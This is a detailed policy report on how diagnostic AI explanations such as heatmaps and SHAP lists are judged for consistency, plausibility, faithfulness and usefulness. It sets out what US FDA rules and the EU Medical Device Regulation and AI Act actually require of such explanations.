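# Explainability requirements for clinical AI and what they verify

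## Explanations of diagnostic AI and four ways to judge them

Diagnostic AI is software that takes a patient's data, most often a medical image, and returns a finding, which may be a label such as "pneumonia", a risk score, or a mark on the part of the scan that may show disease. Radiologists use it to read mammograms, detect lung nodules and flag bleeding in the brain. Some products also show an explanation, meaning anything they present to the user as the reason for the output, such as a coloured overlay on the scan or a few sentences of text.

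Regulators, lawmakers and medical bodies hold that clinicians should be able to understand the output of diagnostic AI products, and providing an explanation seems the natural way to meet that demand. But an explanation can be good in one respect and worthless in another, so it matters a great deal which one a reviewer examines.

### From a scan to a score

Most image classifiers in radiology are neural networks, which pass an image through a long series of arithmetic steps, or layers. The most common design for images is the convolutional network, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes in its glossary of digital health terms. Software first resizes the scan and standardises its pixel values. The first layer then slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixels by the filter's numbers and adds up the results. The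 sum is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge. Later layers repeat the operation on these sums, combining edges into textures and textures into larger shapes. The last layer produces one number per possible label, such as 0.82 for "pneumonia" on a chest X-ray.

The network learns the numbers in its filters, called weights, from thousands of labelled scans. After each batch of scans, an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly so that the scores move closer to the labels. A score of 0.82 can be read as 82 in 100 such patients having pneumonia only if the developer has calibrated the model by adjusting its scores until they match the observed frequency of disease.

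The developer of a diagnostic model can print every weight and every intermediate sum for a given patient. The model is still called a "black box" because there are typically millions of these numbers, none corresponds neatly to a sign that a radiologist would name, and its score depends on all of them together.

Training also favours any feature that predicts the label, whether or not it is a sign of disease. Researchers call a predictive feature that is not a sign of disease a shortcut. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026), a review for radiologists, collects several cases. Models for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) relied on the chest drains that doctors insert to treat it. Models for pneumonia and COVID-19 relied on traces of portable scanners and of particular hospitals. A pneumothorax model that detects drains can do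 well on a test set and then miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Overall accuracy will not reveal this problem, which is probably the best practical argument for wanting an explanation.

### What a clinician may see

The most widely used explanation in radiology is the heatmap, or saliency map, an overlay that colours the parts of an image said to have influenced the output. Grad-CAM, a common way of making one, uses the stack of small grids of numbers in the network's last convolutional layer. For each grid, it computes how much the output score would rise if each number rose slightly, and averages these sensitivities over the grid. It then multiplies each grid by its average sensitivity, adds the results together, and replaces negative values with zero. In symbols, the map is max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ), where Aᵏ is the k-th grid and αₖ its average sensitivity. The grids are much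 coarser than the scan, so software stretches the map to fit, which makes it look like soft blobs.

Other methods define influence differently. LIME, for example, hides regions of the image in many combinations and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. Two methods applied to the same network and scan can therefore produce different maps, one highlighting a lung mass and the other the edge of the image. Durak and colleagues warn against picking whichever map fits clinical intuition, since doing so uses the audit to confirm what the reader already believed.

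A bounding box is a rectangle around a suspected lesion. Developers often train a detector to output boxes, in which case the box is part of the answer. It shows where the finding is but not what in the image produced the score, though a clinician may still take it as the reason for the score.

For models that use laboratory values or health records, the explanation is usually a list of weighted inputs. A method called SHAP gives each input a share of the prediction by estimating how much the prediction changes when that input is added to different combinations of the others. In a model of heart disease, blood pressure and cholesterol might have the largest weights.

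Some systems show a similar past case with a known diagnosis. Some of these calculate the score from the scan's resemblance to stored examples. Others use a separate search tool to find the past case, so its resemblance to the scan may have nothing to do with the score. A counterfactual image is a version of the patient's own scan, altered so that it would have received a different output. For example, a high-risk mammogram might be redrawn with a smaller, smoother lesion.

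Written rationales come from language models that handle images as well as text. They are persuasive because they read like a colleague's reasoning, but they may be plausible text generated alongside the answer rather than an account of how the model reached it. Regulators are still working out how to treat these products. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper asking for comment on how to evaluate medical devices built on generative AI.

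Researchers disagree about whether a confidence figure belongs on this list. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) includes it among the forms an explanation can take. Durak and colleagues treat it as a complement to an explanation, because it concerns how far to rely on an output and not why the model produced it. The second view seems right, since "Malignant, confidence 94%" gives no reason for the diagnosis.

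### Consistency, plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness

Lago and colleagues, who work at the FDA, build their framework for assessing explanations on four properties. (They call one of them fidelity; most researchers call it faithfulness.)

Consistency is how little an explanation changes when the input changes in ways that should not matter. If a technician repeats a mammogram at a slightly lower X-ray dose, the heatmap should highlight the same area, because the breast has not changed. When Lago and colleagues varied the dose and rotation of synthetic mammograms, the heatmaps shifted noticeably while the model's accuracy stayed steady.

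Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what an expert would point to. On a pneumonia patient's X-ray, a plausible heatmap colours the area of lung where a radiologist would expect to see the infection. Researchers usually measure plausibility by how much the explanation overlaps with a region that experts have outlined.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation agrees with what the model used. If a classifier separates sick patients from healthy ones using patient information in the background of the image, a faithful heatmap colours the background and leaves the organ blank. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, divide faithfulness into soundness and completeness. An explanation is sound if what it conveys is true of the model, and complete if it conveys enough to compute the output.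 The output can't be computed from a heatmap, so heatmaps are never complete and can realistically be judged only on how sound they are.

Usefulness is whether showing the explanation improves the clinician's decisions. To test this, researchers have physicians diagnose X-rays with and without arrows on the finding and compare the results. This test needs new work from clinicians, whereas a developer can check the other three criteria on stored data. The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness goes back to Jacovi and Goldberg. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) summarises them as arguing that only faithfulness can be evaluated without human judgement.

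The evidence suggests that a good result on one property gives no assurance about the others. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) trained a classifier on breast MRI scans and made heatmaps with seven methods. In malignant cases, most of the methods designed to explain a particular diagnosis marked the lesion. The team then removed patches of each test image, starting with those the map ranked highest, and measured how fast the model's confidence fell. On their scale, where lower is better, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and a method called GMAR about 0.445, against 0.512 for removing patches at random. So maps that a radiologist might have found equally acceptable differed considerably in how much the highlighted patches mattered to the model. The classifier was weak, with 57% accuracy, and the gaps shrank when the team painted patches black instead of cutting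 them out of the computation, but the study is enough to show that plausibility cannot substitute for faithfulness.

This mismatch can arise because a lesion is often conspicuous, so a map that mostly traces the image's structure will highlight it regardless of what the model computed. Durak and colleagues consider a plausible but unfaithful map more worrying than a faithful but implausible one, because nobody can tell it from a genuine explanation by eye. A faithful but implausible map, such as one that colours a chest drain, at least lets the reader notice a fault. A reviewer who rejected every implausible explanation would therefore discard the maps that expose shortcuts.

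Consistency is no better as a guide to faithfulness. An overlay that coloured the same oval on every scan would be perfectly consistent but would not show how the model reached its diagnosis. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave 150 medical exam questions to six language models, ten times each, and measured how similar each model's stated reasons were across runs. They also deleted the clinical concepts each model had cited, one at a time, and checked whether the answer changed. MiniMax's reasons had a similarity of 0.88 out of 1, but only 13% of the concepts it cited changed the answer when removed. A version of DeepSeek-R1 had the least stable reasons (0.66) and the highest share of concepts that changed the answer (33%). Repeating a question is not quite the same test as altering the input harmlessly, and the percentages may be too low because an answer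 can survive a deletion when another clue in the question supports it. Even so, choosing between these two models by consistency would have favoured the one with less faithful explanations.

The inference also fails in the other direction. If the model itself is sensitive to a small change in X-ray dose, a faithful heatmap must change too, and the instability comes from the model.

An explanation can be useful even when no model produced it. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, showed 223 physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. About half were told that the advice came from an AI model named CHEST-AI, and the rest that it came from a radiologist. In fact, a radiologist had prepared all of it, including the arrows that appeared on some of the images. The arrows raised the accuracy of internal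 and emergency medicine physicians by 5.66%; a gain of 3.41% among radiologists was not statistically significant. The arrows seem to have helped even though there was no computation for them to be faithful to. However, Gaube and colleagues gave only correct advice and counted a diagnosis as accurate when the physician agreed with that advice, so the results would have been the same if the arrows had merely made physicians more compliant.

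A printout of every weight and intermediate sum in a model would be as sound and complete as an explanation can be, but no clinician could use it.

### Transparency, explanation and interpretability

Rules and guidance often treat "transparent", "explainable" and "interpretable" as near-synonyms, although they refer to three different things. Transparency means disclosing facts about the product that hold across patients: what it is for, which data the developer trained and tested it on, how accurate it is in which groups, and where it is known to fail. An explanation covers a single output for one patient. A model is interpretable if a person can follow its calculation, as with a short decision tree or a score that adds points for age and blood pressure. Markus and colleagues note that such a model guarantees faithfulness. A post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces for an already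 trained model, is not guaranteed to be faithful.

A manufacturer can supply any of these without the others. For example, it might publish detailed error rates for a network whose workings nobody can follow, or provide a heatmap but disclose nothing about the patients in its test set.

Official wording does not clearly separate transparency from explainability. *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of principles that FDA issued with the Canadian and British regulators in 2024, defines transparency as clear communication of appropriate information about a device, including its performance "and, when available, logic". Logic covers how the device reached an output, and explainability is the degree to which a person can understand that logic. Both count as aspects of transparency. Under this definition, a device with no explanation can still be transparent if its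 logic is not available.

The FDA's non-binding educational glossary borrows a definition of interpretability as the "meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes". By this definition, an output is interpretable to a nurse who knows that a score above 0.8 sends a scan to the front of the reading queue, even if the nurse has no idea why the model gave that score. Markus and colleagues use the same word for how easily a human can understand an explanation. A requirement that software be "interpretable" could therefore apply to the output, the explanation or the model, and a manufacturer could meet one version of the requirement while failing the other two.

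### Who reviews devices

In the United States, the FDA decides whether a medical device may go on sale. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorisations of AI-enabled devices up to the end of 2025. Radiology accounted for 77.5% of those from the last three years, and 96.2% of all the devices counted came through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. By September 2026 the total had reached about 1,600, according to Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. In the European Union, notified bodies do this work instead of a central agency. A notified body is an independent organisation designated by a member state, and the manufacturer must engage one to assess its device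 before the device can carry the CE mark and go on sale, unless the device falls in a low risk class. The Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026) surveyed all 53 notified bodies, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) sets uniform procedures for their assessments.

These reviewers could not have borrowed an established test of explanations from the research literature. Durak and colleagues cite a systematic review of radiology studies published between 2016 and early 2021, in which 179 deep learning studies included some form of explanation and only one of them formally measured its quality. When a rule requires a diagnostic device's output to be understandable, which of the four properties does anyone measure?

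## What US law and FDA guidance ask for

US law comes closest to requiring an explanation in a 2016 statute, which sets the condition that a clinician must be able to review the basis of a software recommendation. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify under that statute, so the condition does not apply to products that show heatmaps. The rules for those products require tests of how accurate the device is and how well clinicians perform with it, but they do not require any test of an explanation.

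### Four criteria for escaping regulation

Clinical decision support software gives health professionals information or advice about a patient, such as a warning that two drugs interact. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some of this software from the legal definition of a medical device, so developers can sell it without FDA review. The exclusion is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and the agency's current reading of it is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document dated 29 January. To qualify, software must meet all four of these criteria:

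1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiogram (ECG).
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
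4. It enables that professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on the software.

All four criteria concern the software's intended purpose. None sets a required level of performance, and Criterion 4 includes no measure of how well a clinician can review the basis for the software's recommendations.

Criteria 1 and 2 sort software by its inputs. A radiologist's written report counts as medical information, and the FDA does not intend to regulate software that uses the report to draft a summary and a diagnostic recommendation for the radiologist to revise. Software that also analyses the scan to produce the findings is a device. A single blood glucose result is also medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern.

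Criterion 3 excludes software that replaces or directs the professional's judgement. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted this as requiring software to offer a list of options. It now chooses not to regulate software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The law firm Covington points out that the agency has not defined when only one recommendation is appropriate, and that it does not directly address how AI products could meet the criteria.

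### What satisfies Criterion 4

The FDA recommends four things to developers who want to meet the independent-review condition:

- State the product's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for.
- Identify the inputs, with plain-language instructions on how to obtain them, why they are relevant and what quality they need.
- Describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. The description should cover the general method (the FDA's examples include expert panels, statistical modelling and AI), the data behind it, and the results of clinical studies.
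- Show, in the software's output, relevant facts about the patient and anything unknown, such as a missing or corrupted input.

None of this is binding, and a developer may achieve the same end another way. The first three items can go in the labelling, which in US law includes the manual and other written material that comes with a product. They are the same for every patient, so they provide transparency about the product but do not explain any single output. The last item concerns the individual patient, but a notice that a potassium result is missing does not explain the recommendation.

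The FDA goes further in its commentary and says it expects professionals to understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. One of its examples is software that applies practice guidelines to list treatments for end-stage kidney disease and shows how the patient's data match the guidelines' criteria. This explanation is faithful by construction because the software produces the list by doing this matching.

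Another example is software that suggests follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease, based on their age and daily step count. It displays the patient's average next to those of similar people in a database and flags days with no data. If a neural network had produced the suggestions, the same display could be accurate and easy to read but unrelated to the network's calculation. The FDA does not recommend any check that would detect this mismatch.

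The agency also describes software that fails Criterion 4. The software reads a patient's medical record, including the latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and disclosed its purpose, users and patient population. It still fails because the professional cannot tell which information it considers, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or what "key variables" influenced the recommendation.

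The words "key variables" are probably the best evidence in US guidance that the FDA requires explanations. A developer could respond by displaying a list of weighted inputs, such as one from SHAP. An inaccurate list would not satisfy the passage as written, but the FDA recommends no test of whether a list is accurate. Software that meets all four criteria is also not a device, so its developer does not have to submit anything to the FDA before selling it. This means the FDA does not normally examine the basis for the software's output before sale, even where US law makes a reviewable basis a condition.

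The only test the FDA mentions under Criterion 4 is usability testing, which developers may need "in some cases". This could show whether clinicians find and understand the information, but not whether the explanation is correct.

The FDA also holds that software for urgent decisions cannot meet Criterion 4, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. Covington notes that the agency placed this limit under Criterion 3 in 2022. The agency reasons in part that people tend to over-rely on automated suggestions, especially under time pressure. According to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a commentary on the guidance by the law firm Cooley, the only evidence the FDA cites for this tendency is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. The limit still seems sensible, because a professional who has no time to read an explanation cannot use it.

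### Image software is always a device

Criterion 4 is a condition for falling outside device regulation, and it places no duty on products that remain regulated. For example, a chest X-ray classifier analyses an image, so it fails Criterion 1 and is a device with or without a perfectly faithful explanation that any radiologist can follow.

The FDA is fairly clear about which products remain regulated as devices. Its examples include software that highlights abnormalities in an image, measures a suspected nodule, or ranks possible diagnoses by how a lesion looks. ECG software is also a device because it analyses a signal. Among the forms of explanation that diagnostic products use, lists of weighted inputs, which are used for models that rely on laboratory values and health records, are the most likely to fall under Criterion 4.

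The law requires a reviewable basis from a guideline-matching tool but not from a cancer detector. The rationale is that the FDA does not need to regulate a tool whose recommendations clinicians can check themselves. Otherwise, it reviews evidence that the device works. This review supports the device's explanation only if the evidence includes a test of it.

### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Class I devices need only meet general controls, which apply to all devices. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which are requirements specific to one type of device. Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route, in which the manufacturer must show that its own device is safe and effective.

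Any device that was not on the market before 28 May 1976 starts in class III. FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) describes two ways out of that class. Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer must show that its device is equivalent to an older one, called the predicate. If there is no suitable predicate, the manufacturer can make a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to classify a new type of device. If the agency puts the device in class II, it writes special controls for the whole type, and the product can serve as a predicate for later ones. Viz.ai made such a request in September 2017 for ContaCT, which notifies clinicians of urgent scans. The FDA granted it in February 2018, creating the category of triage software.

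The FDA can also move an existing type of device to a lower class. *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (FDA, 2020) did this for software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, breast ultrasounds, and X-rays of the lungs and teeth, which had needed premarket approval and now needs only a 510(k). One commenter asked the FDA to add special controls on collecting data after sale, retraining clinicians periodically and assuring quality. The agency declined all three, citing nearly 20 years of experience with the devices and no reports of related adverse events or malfunctions in the past 10 years. This record is some evidence that the devices are safe, but very little evidence that they mark areas for the right reasons, because a radiologist who sees a correct mark has nothing to report, whatever the software based it on.

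Every later manufacturer of a product type must therefore meet the same special controls as the first. If those controls don't include a test of explanations, a 510(k) applicant has no legal obligation to supply one.

### What the special controls require

The special controls for diagnostic imaging software are binding federal regulations. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, has a separate section for each type of device. Four sections cover the software radiologists use to sort, mark and diagnose images.

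| Section of 21 CFR | What the software does | What testing must show |
|---|---|---|
| 892.2060 | Characterises lesions as suspicious for cancer | Clinicians read images better with it; results for the software alone |
| 892.2070 | Marks areas that may be abnormal | Clinicians read images better with it; the performance of the software alone |
| 892.2080 | Notifies clinicians of urgent scans | Triage is effective, for example because clinicians review urgent scans sooner; results for the software alone |
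| 892.2090 | Finds, locates and characterises fractures, lesions and other findings | Clinicians detect or diagnose better with it; the accuracy of the software alone, including the accuracy of any location it gives |

All four sections also require a detailed description of the algorithm, covering its inputs, outputs, major components and limitations. The test data must include enough cases from important groups of patients. The labelling must describe the patients and users the device is for, the situations in which it may fail, and the results of the performance tests. None of the four sections mentions explanations. The closest requirement is in section 892.2090, which requires the instructions to cover how the user should interpret the output.

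Section 892.2090 requires "localization accuracy testing" of any device that outputs a location. If a fracture detector draws a box on a wrist X-ray, for example, the manufacturer compares the box with the fracture's actual location, usually as marked by experts. The box can pass this test even if the model's fracture score depends largely on a plaster cast at the edge of the image. A test of faithfulness would have to compare the box with the calculation that produced the score.

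This is a good way to test a box as part of the device's answer, but not as a reason for the score. It is less clear whether the localisation requirement covers heatmaps. If a manufacturer presents a heatmap as showing where the disease is, the requirement seems to apply, and the evidence will be about the heatmap's plausibility. If the manufacturer presents it as background to the score, the requirement arguably does not apply.

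Of the four sections, only section 892.2080 bears directly on heatmaps, and it excludes them. It defines triage software as software that "does not mark, highlight, or direct users' attention" to a location in the original image. In its database entry for this type of product, the FDA adds that the software provides no information from its image analysis other than triage and notification. When the FDA created the category, one risk it identified was that clinicians would use the software's output to interpret the scan, which a heatmap would encourage. As a result, a radiologist who receives an alert learns that the scan is urgent but not why.

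Usefulness is better tested. To show that clinicians perform better with a device, a manufacturer usually runs a reader study, in which clinicians interpret the same cases with and without the device. For software under section 892.2070, the marks are the whole output, so a reader study directly tests whether they help. If a product shows a diagnosis, a score and a heatmap together, an improvement could come from any of them. To find out whether the heatmap contributed, the manufacturer would also need readings with the diagnosis and score but no heatmap, which the special controls do not require.

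The special controls may still catch some shortcuts without any explanation. The test data must contain enough cases from subsets defined by "clinically relevant confounders" (factors that could distort the result). If a pneumothorax model relies on chest drains, it will be less accurate for patients who have none, and a manufacturer will see this if it reports their results separately. This is probably better evidence than a heatmap for a shortcut that somebody has thought of, because it measures the harm directly. It does not work for shortcuts that nobody suspected or recorded.

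### When the model changes

Manufacturers often want to retrain a model after it goes on sale. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, a predetermined change control plan sets out which modifications the manufacturer will make to an AI device and how it will assess them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA gives its recommendations for these plans in its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (current version August 2025).

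In June 2026 the FDA wrote these plans into a special control, a first for this group of imaging rules. Section 892.2055 of the eCFR covers machine-learning software that takes measurements from images, for example by outlining an organ. The manufacturer must document its planned changes, their risks and how it will validate each change. The labelling must include a version history and the device's current performance. The section's examples of performance measures all concern the software's output, for instance how closely its outline of a structure matches the reference outline.

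A retrained model can be as accurate as the previous version but rely on different features, so a test of the earlier version's heatmaps would not carry over to the new one. Section 892.2055 does not require manufacturers to conduct such a test, either initially or after retraining.

### Guidance on AI-enabled devices

Three further documents, none of them binding, cover AI devices in general. The first is a set of ten principles for good machine learning practice that the FDA published with the Canadian and British regulators in 2021. Under Principle 7, developers should focus on "the performance of the Human-AI Team" and not just on the model in isolation, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). This is a reason to run reader studies, and so to measure usefulness.

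The second is the 2024 set of transparency principles, which come closer to addressing explanations because they cover a device's logic. They include no way to check that a manufacturer's account of that logic accurately describes the model.

The 2025 document is a draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit for review, and it contains the FDA's most direct statements about explanations. The FDA gives heatmaps as an example of a display that users might switch on or off, and asks manufacturers to describe how such settings could affect decisions. It wants the labelling to explain any visualisation that adds context to the output. It also asks for a description of the model detailed enough for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent one, though the equivalent model would be just as opaque as the original.

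In an appendix on transparency, the FDA warns that explainability tools "could also significantly mislead users" if the manufacturer has not designed and validated them well, so it recommends validating explainability metrics and visualisations "through appropriate testing". This is the only passage in these documents that asks for a test of the explanations themselves, and it does not name a test, a measure or a passing score. The FDA refers to validation "for the target user group", which suggests a study of whether clinicians understand the display. A manufacturer could run such a study on a heatmap that had nothing to do with its model and reasonably believe that it had followed the recommendation.

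A user can follow a simple decision tree, but in another appendix the FDA writes that it may not be feasible to explain a deep neural network's recommendation well enough for the user to completely understand its basis, even with full information on the network's inputs, nodes and weights. The agency concludes that users may be unable to verify easily and independently whether the device's recommendations are appropriate.

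These two positions are compatible because an explanation can be sound without being complete. A manufacturer could test whether the regions highlighted in a heatmap affected the score while acknowledging that they don't fully explain it. The draft does not draw this distinction. Its example of a model card, a short standard summary of a device, has entries for accuracy, known failure modes, training data and risks, but none for how the manufacturer tested an explanation.

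The draft recommends something like a consistency test, but only for the device's output. The FDA notes that an image classifier may be sensitive to small shifts, rotations or changes in light, and suggests measuring how much the output varies across repeated measurements. A manufacturer running this test could also save the heatmaps and measure how much they vary, with little extra work.

The FDA issued the draft in January 2025, marked "Not for Implementation", and later put the final version on its B-list for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. The agency's device centre publishes documents on that list only "as resources permit", according to *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*. FDA staff have gone further in their research. The framework by Lago and colleagues includes faithfulness as a property to measure, but a research paper creates no expectation that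 manufacturers must meet.

### The federal health-IT rule

The federal health-IT office has separate disclosure requirements for AI built into electronic health records. Its rule, published in January 2024, requires developers of certified record software to give users "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supply, including each tool's purpose, the data behind it, how the developer validated it and how well it performs. In December 2025 the office proposed removing these requirements. Like most of what the FDA recommends under Criterion 4, the attributes are facts about the product. Removing them could reduce what hospitals can learn about a tool, but wouldn't affect whether anyone checks the reasons it gives for a particular patient.

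### Do these texts add up to an explainability standard?

Some people who advise manufacturers read the FDA's position differently. In *If Your AI Can't Explain Itself, Can FDA Authorize It?*, Ramnath and Narayanan concede that the agency has no separate guidance on explainability, but argue that the 2021 principles, the recommendations on change control plans and an international framework for the clinical evaluation of software together create "an effective explainability standard". They imagine a diagnostic tool with 99% sensitivity that the FDA sends back because reviewers cannot determine what the model is doing or why. They write that manufacturers increasingly report receiving letters that raise this problem, and typically spend six months to a year fixing it.

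This is a plausible account of how reviewers behave. They can ask questions that no regulation spells out, and a manufacturer has to answer them to get its device cleared. However, the article quotes none of the letters. It reports that reviewers complained that the manufacturer did not explain how the model derives its output, analyse subgroups sufficiently, or make clear how the device performs on unusual inputs. A manufacturer could answer the first complaint by describing the model's design and training, and the other two with accuracy figures.

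The three texts provide less support than Ramnath and Narayanan suggest. Ramnath and Narayanan call the transparency requirement in the 2021 principles "not discretionary", but the principles are non-binding guidance. Change control plans are optional, and a manufacturer that wants one must document its algorithm and the limits of future changes, which again requires description. The international framework calls for evidence that the software's output is clinically associated with the patient's condition. Ramnath and Narayanan infer that the developer must be able to explain its model. That doesn't follow, because a study can show that high scores are associated with cancer even if nobody knows how the model produces them.

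Much of the disagreement is about what "explainability" means. Ramnath and Narayanan want manufacturers to record where their data came from, define who may override the device, and present the output in terms clinicians understand, but not necessarily to expose how the AI works internally. This report calls most of that transparency, and they are right that the FDA asks for a lot of it. Only one item on their checklist concerns faithfulness: whether the manufacturer can show the FDA "exactly which inputs drove each output". The special controls don't require this. The closest match in the FDA's guidance is the passage on "key variables", which concerns software that does not analyse images.

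Ramnath and Narayanan's claim about De Novo requests is easier to check. They write that the standard is even more demanding there, because reviewers must understand the algorithm well enough to write special controls for every later device of the type. The FDA wrote the special controls for triage software after a De Novo request for ContaCT. Those controls require a detailed description of the algorithm and evidence that the triage works. They don't require later manufacturers to show which parts of a scan drive the alerts, even if the reviewers learned this about ContaCT.

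## What the EU Medical Device Regulation and AI Act ask for

As written, EU law requires more than US law. The AI Act will require the manufacturers of most diagnostic AI, including products that analyse images, to enable hospitals and clinicians to interpret the output. Notified bodies will be able to run their own tests and, as a last resort, inspect the trained model. But neither the Act nor the EU's device rules require anyone to check that an explanation reflects how the model reached its output. The Act's main duties for devices do not start until 2 August 2028.

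### Performance, validation and information

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, sets general safety and performance requirements for devices in Annex I. Annex II describes the technical documentation in which a manufacturer shows that its device meets those requirements. Neither annex requires a device to explain its output.

Most of Annex I's requirements for diagnostic software concern how well it works. Point 15.1 requires a diagnostic device to have "sufficient accuracy, precision and stability" for its purpose, and the manufacturer to state the limits of its accuracy. Point 17 requires software to perform repeatably and reliably, and the manufacturer to verify and validate it in line with the state of the art. A model that relies on a shortcut could meet all these requirements.

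Point 5 requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use error from a device's ergonomic features and to consider its users' knowledge and training. A heatmap that leads a radiologist to trust a wrong score is arguably such a risk, so a manufacturer that displays one should probably include it in its risk analysis. Annex I mentions the interpretation of results only in point 22.2, which requires manufacturers of devices for lay people, such as home tests, to reduce the risk that users misread the result. The maker of a cancer detector has no equivalent duty towards radiologists beyond the general one on use error.

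The instructions for use provide transparency about the product, because they must state the device's purpose, performance characteristics, remaining risks and any specifications the user needs, in terms "readily understood by the intended user".

Annex II of the Medical Device Regulation comes slightly closer to requiring an explanation. The technical documentation must describe the device's "principles of operation" and its mode of action, "scientifically demonstrated if necessary". A manufacturer could answer that its device is a convolutional network trained on labelled X-rays, which would be true but would not show why any patient received a particular score. A strict notified body could ask for scientific evidence of which image features the model relies on, but the annex does not oblige it to.

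The regulation also requires a clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer assesses the clinical data on its device. The Medical Device Coordination Group, which consists of member state representatives, states in its AI guidance document 2025-6 that clinical validation must demonstrate that the device is safe and provides "accurate, reliable, and clinically relevant outputs" (MDCG, 2025). Like US reader studies, such validation can provide evidence of usefulness but not of faithfulness.

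The device regulation could still require evidence of faithfulness if the manufacturer claims it. Point 1 of Annex I requires a device to achieve the performance its manufacturer intends, and the technical file must contain test results that demonstrate this. If a manufacturer claims that its heatmap shows which regions raised the score, a notified body can ask for proof, and overlap with a radiologist's outline does not prove it. However, the manufacturer can avoid having to provide this proof by claiming only that the heatmap highlights areas worth a second look.

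### Which devices the AI Act covers

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6(1), medical AI is high-risk if it is a device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body has to assess it. According to MDCG, this includes AI devices in classes IIa, IIb and III, but not most class I devices. Most AI devices are in class IIa or higher.

Devices that a hospital makes and uses only on its own premises are not high-risk under the AI Act, because no notified body assesses them. A hospital that trains its own pneumonia classifier is therefore exempt from the Act's interpretability requirements, although its radiologists need to understand the output as much as those using a commercial product.

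### Article 13: transparency for the hospital

The AI Act's main transparency duty is in Article 13(1), which requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority, which for a diagnostic device is usually the hospital. The quotation is from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's markup of the changes legislators made to the Act in July.

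The Act does not define "interpret", which could mean two things. In a modest sense, a radiologist can interpret a pneumonia score of 0.82 if she knows that the score is calibrated, how often the model is wrong, and for which patients it tends to fail. In a more demanding sense, she also needs to know why this patient scored 0.82. Article 13 calls only for "an appropriate type and degree of transparency", which leaves room for the modest sense.

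Article 13(3) of the AI Act requires the instructions for use to state every product's purpose and level of accuracy. The two items closest to explanations are required only "where applicable": the system's technical capability "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output", and information that enables deployers to interpret the output. This probably means that a manufacturer must describe an explanation feature if the product has one, and has nothing to describe if the product returns only a score. Because the clause is about capabilities the system already has, it is hard to read the condition as applying whenever an output needs explaining, which would cover every neural network.

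To check compliance with Article 13(3), a notified body could ask for the instructions for use and the evidence behind them. A manufacturer with a heatmap might explain what the colours mean and add localisation evidence, which measures how much the heatmap overlaps the region that experts marked as diseased. This would probably be enough, because Article 13(3) requires a description, not a test.

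Article 13(2) may be more useful to a demanding reviewer because it requires the information in the instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". If a manufacturer writes in the instructions that the heatmap shows what the model relied on, that claim must be correct. Localisation evidence cannot establish that it is, but the manufacturer can avoid the problem with cautious wording, as under the device regulation.

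### Article 14: oversight by the clinician

Article 14 concerns the people who oversee a system while it is in use, so it applies more directly to the radiologist. The manufacturer must supply the system in a way that enables these people, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
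- correctly interpret the output
- disregard or override the output
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it

The wording on interpretation is the most plausible candidate for an explainability requirement. Users must be able to interpret the output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". A heatmap is presumably one of these tools. But the tools are only an example, so a manufacturer could argue that good user training and a calibrated score are enough. A notified body could ask how the manufacturer knows that radiologists interpret the output correctly. The manufacturer would most likely answer with a usability study, perhaps with localisation evidence that the heatmap points to the right place.

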